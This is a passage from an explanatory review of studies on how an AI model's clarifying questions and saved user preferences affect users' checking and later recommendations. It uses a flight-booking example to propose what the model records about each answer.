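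People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged, both correct ones (76% compared with 61%) and faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). The table includes only the faulty recommendations.

| | Not asked | Asked | Asked, fault in a part the questions touched | Asked, fault elsewhere |
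|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

People who had been asked questions were more likely to accept a fault, and less likely to name it, if it was in a part the questions had touched on than if it was elsewhere. Both differences were statistically significant. Every fault appeared equally often in both places, so the results don't depend on some faults being easier to spot. When the fault was elsewhere, people did about as well as those who had not been asked anything.

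The comparison between the two main groups is harder to interpret because the assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendations. People who were not asked got a quiet or central hotel at random, and some presumably rejected it because they wanted the other kind. They requested changes because of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for people who were asked. This alone would lower their acceptance rate, even if both groups checked equally carefully.

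Some evidence suggests that it explains part of the gap. People who were asked accepted correct recommendations 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points for people who were not asked, so both groups were about equally good at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they named the fault or said they had noticed it.

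The comparison within the group that was asked questions has the same problem. The parts covered by a question matched the person's taste, while the remaining part was random. Someone who hoped for a quiet hotel and gets a central one may read that paragraph more closely and notice the price. Zheng and colleagues therefore can't tell whether people read less closely because the assistant had asked or because the result suited them. They think both contributed. People may also have read faster because the questions had already made them think about the options.

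A study could separate these explanations by collecting people's tastes several days earlier and then giving them tailored recommendations without asking anything in the conversation. If they checked just as little, the tailoring would be the likely cause.

People who were asked questions felt better understood and reported less need to double-check, but they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant. Participants didn't have to live in the flat or pay for the hotel, so people may be more careful with real decisions. But participants were also told to compare each recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on screen, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

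For the academic, it matters little which explanation is right, because an assistant that asks about flights will normally use the answer. After asking whether the academic prefers a cheap flight or a fast one, the assistant should check for itself that the chosen flight arrives before the conference dinner and fits the department's budget. Zheng and colleagues recommend extra checks like this on the parts the assistant has asked about. They also suggest showing users which requirements it has checked, but warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less careful. They haven't tested either suggestion.

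### Applying an answer too widely

If the academic once chose a cheap ten-hour journey and the assistant saved "prefers cheap flights", it may later book a similar journey for an invited speaker. The academic may still prefer cheap flights, but that has nothing to do with the speaker.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested eight language models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same request and saved preference, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs counted. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later, although it had picked a suitable answer from a list. Recognising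 the right answer therefore seems easier than writing one. *BenchPreS* (2026) also found that models overuse saved preferences, applying them in up to 86% of the cases where they should have left them out.

Sometimes the assistant loses the context when it saves the answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated four users over 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about how an assistant should work with them, such as when it should ask before acting. An assistant that kept notes in a file picked the right preference 59% of the time, while one with no memory did so 50% of the time. But when a preference differed between work and private life, the assistant with notes got both versions right in only 14% of cases, compared with 22% without memory.

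One simulated user had asked the assistant, in a private matter, to handle one task at a time. The assistant recorded this as a general rule and applied it to the user's work, where the user wanted something else. When given the correct preference for each situation, the assistants got both settings right almost every time, which suggests that better records would help.

Three other memory systems that searched stored conversations, or extracts from them, did no better than having no memory. They tended to retrieve what had happened but not how the user had reacted. In one case, two systems had stored a user's objection to an unwanted reminder but retrieved only other events, while the third retrieved the reminder without the objection. The users in this study were language models, but these systems could miss a real user's objection just as easily.

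### What to save from one answer

These findings suggest that the assistant should write down something like the record below after the academic picks the slow flight. This is an inference from studies of other tasks, since nobody seems to have tested such a record.

| What to save | In the trip example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | "Which would you rather book?" Ten hours for $400, listed first, or six hours for $520. "The cheap one, I suppose." | The wording or order may have affected the answer |
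| The case | The department was paying, and the academic had a free day before the talk | The answer may not fit other trips |
| How sure the academic was | "I suppose", after a long pause | People change their answers to difficult questions more often |
| What the assistant inferred | An hour is probably worth less than $30 on trips like this | The assistant can drop a bad inference without losing the answer |
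| When to ask again | If someone else pays, the academic speaks on the day of arrival, or the faster flight costs less than $30 per hour saved | The old answer doesn't settle these cases |

The assistant should record how sure the academic said they were, and label its own guesses as guesses. For example, a long pause may mean that the choice was hard or that the academic was interrupted. The assistant could ask, "Is that how you usually choose, or just for this trip?" Any answer is useful, including "I don't know".

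The last row follows from this choice, which set a limit of $30 an hour. If the faster flight costs $160 more next time, the assistant can reasonably book the slow one again on a similar trip. If it costs only $20 more, or $5 an hour, the old answer doesn't show whether the academic would pay.

Time alone is a poor reason to ask again, since the studies have mixed findings on how long a constructed preference lasts. The stakes are a better guide to whether to ask. Suppose there is a 24% chance that the academic would now choose differently, and that the wrong flight would be $40 worse by their own values. Relying on the old answer then costs them about $10 on average, which may justify a quick question. If the difference were $4, the expected cost would be about $1, and the assistant should not ask again.

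Some decisions also allow a second look before they become final. If the academic can cancel the ticket for free within 24 hours, the assistant could hold the booking and show both flights again that evening, with the fast one first. By then, much of the exaggeration that Simon and colleagues observed might have faded. Doing this for every booking would be irritating, but it might be worthwhile for an expensive flight that the academic was clearly unsure about choosing.

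To find out whether a preference has lasted, the assistant should ask before it mentions the old answer, because people tend to go along with what they are told they chose. If the answers differ, it can show both and ask what changed. The academic may reply that this time they are speaking on the day they land. In that case, both answers were right, and the assistant should save the reason with each. If the academic can't say what changed, the assistant should keep both answers, mark the preference as unsettled, and ask before acting on it when the choice is expensive or hard to undo.

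When the assistant reuses an answer without asking, it can show the choice it made: "Last time you took the slower flight to save $120. I've held the slower one again, which saves $130. The faster one would get you there four hours earlier." The academic can then compare two real flights, and a choice between them is easier to correct than a profile entry like "prefers cheap flights".
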